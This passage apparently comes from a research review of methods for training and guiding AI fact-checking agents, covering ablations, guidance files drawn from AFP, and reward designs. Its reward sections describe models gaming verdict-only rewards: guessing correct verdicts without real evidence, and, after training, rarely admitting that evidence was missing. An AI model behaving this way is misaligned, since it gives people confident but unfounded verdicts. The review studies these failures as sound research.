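Rewarding only the final answer did not improve on imitation training, while including the segment and step rewards added about 4 points. Some of that gain may come from more searching. Compared with a standard method that ranks attempts against each other, the combined rewards raised the average score from 61.2 to 64.7 and the number of searches from 47.7 to 63.6.

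Removing the Falsifier lowered the score by 11.9 points, so the trained system depends on it. But removing it takes away both a second reviewer and the attempt to refute. Comparing the Falsifier with an equally thorough reviewer that has neutral instructions would separate their effects.

The average gain of 3.7 points from adding a Falsifier without training is also less relevant than it looks, because more than half of it came from WideSearch, a benchmark that asks for large collections of facts and has no single candidate to refute. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 2.0 points. Training shows a more convincing pattern, adding 17 points on BrowseComp, where an agent must rule out candidates that fit only some of the clues, but only 1.5 on WideSearch.

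These scores cover only final answers, so they don't measure how often the Falsifier rejects a correct candidate. It is also unclear whether training improved the Falsifier's queries. Dou and colleagues attribute the benefit of reinforcement learning mainly to the Searcher making better use of the reports.

### Written guidance from professional fact-checkers

Agents can also get advice on asking questions without any training. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency AFP into instructions for agents. The instructions consist of a main file and ten reference files. One reference file covers search queries, including common mistakes. Another covers confirmation bias and requires agents to search for counter-evidence. Others cover subjects such as quotations, statistics, reliable sources and when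 to stop searching.

The agent chooses which files to read at each step. Chen and colleagues built the complete system, SkillCheck, on DEFAME, an existing agent that plans searches, reads the results and gives a verdict. They tested both systems on 491 AVeriTeC claims.

| Model | Accuracy without guidance | Accuracy with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 74.2% |
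| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.9% | 69.1% |

The gain for Qwen could be due to chance. On 199 claims checked on the open web, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7.0 points with the three models tested, so each model judged about 11 to 14 more claims correctly. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on AVeriTeC's ready-made document collections.

Reading the guidance raised the model cost of GPT-4o from about 1 cent to 7 cents per claim. GPT-4o mini with the guidance cost less than half a cent per claim and was more accurate than GPT-4o without it.

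To find out which parts mattered, Chen and colleagues tried giving agents the original AFP documents instead, and tried using the new files only during search.

| Guidance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| Original AFP documents | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| New files, while searching | 73.8% | 72.4% |
| New files, while searching and judging | 74.8% | 74.2% |

Practical instructions worked better than the original documents. Most of the gain came from the search stage, but that stage includes choosing sources and deciding when to stop as well as writing queries. Chen and colleagues tested the ten files together, so the results don't show whether the list of query mistakes or the mandatory search for counter-evidence helped.

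The examples suggest that, with guidance, the agents searched more and looked for more authoritative sources, but did not always word their queries neutrally. One claim attributed a remark about seven children and stupid questions to Amy Coney Barrett at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. The agent's first query included "seven kids stupid questions" with or without guidance, but the guidance changed how it judged the evidence. The unguided agent accepted the quotation because Barrett had held up a blank notepad, while the guided agent noticed that the notepad did not prove she had made the remark and correctly rejected the claim.

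The same strictness can lead an agent to reject good evidence. For the true claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas, the agent without guidance accepted estimates of 53% to 54%. The agent with guidance made six searches for official figures, found no exact match for 2020 and reported that it had too little evidence.

Most AVeriTeC claims are false, so stricter checking is more likely to improve results there than on a mostly accurate draft. But the agents' F1 score averaged over all four verdicts also rose, by 1.5 to 6.3 points, so they did not simply reject more claims.

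### When a right verdict earns the reward

Whether a verdict is right is a convenient training signal because a program can compare the verdict with a known label. But a model can reach the right verdict from memory or by guessing, regardless of the questions it asked. *OpenFC* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the verdict gives equal credit to two checks that reach the same verdict after gathering very different evidence.

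This kind of reward can also make a model less likely to report that it found nothing. In an experiment from *EchoSpec* (2026), the reward depended only on matching the correct answer, so a wrong answer and no answer both received no reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of test questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. After training, it declined only 3% to 14%.

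Of the four approaches, only FALCA directly guards against rewarding a right answer reached through a poor search, because it also gives credit for individual steps. VeriFY selects examples by their outcome and doesn't check whether the verification question caused the change of answer. JointCQ doesn't reward verdicts, so a lucky verdict can't earn credit, but its checklist doesn't test whether a query exposes errors. SkillCheck has no reward to exploit, but it can't ensure that an agent follows its guidance well.

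FALCA's protection depends on a judge model recognizing a useful step, which can be difficult. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) asked a judge to rate how relevant each question was to a claim. It gave nearly every question about 0.9 out of 1, including questions that led to the wrong verdict.

Another approach is to reward a model for finding evidence as well as reaching the right verdict. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives full credit for a correct "support" or "refute" verdict only if the model identifies all the evidence that human annotators marked as necessary. The model gets half credit if it finds more than half of that evidence, and none otherwise. This discourages it from checking one part of a claim and guessing the rest. But a correct verdict of "not enough information" gets full credit without any evidence, so a model can still guess that one.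 The method also needs annotated evidence, which a new draft doesn't have.

Roy Dipta and colleagues reward the questions themselves. Their system uses a supplied document to answer several questions about a claim. A judge gives one verdict using all the answers, then more verdicts, each leaving out a different answer.

| | Right verdict without the question | Wrong verdict without the question |
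|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict with all questions** | +½ (redundant) | +1 (necessary) |
| **Wrong verdict with all questions** | −1 (harmful) | 0 (neutral) |

A set of questions receives the score of its lowest-scoring question, so several good questions can't offset a harmful one. Other rewards depend on whether the document can answer each question, whether the question addresses a single point, and whether the answer is faithful to the document.

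This comes closer to measuring whether a question tests a claim, but it counts two questions as redundant if each would expose the same error, even though a second independent check is useful. A leading question can also earn full credit on a true claim because it produces the right verdict, though it should lose credit on false claims, which make up 49% of the training set. A more direct reward would give credit only if the question gets different answers from evidence for a true claim and evidence for a version with one detail changed.
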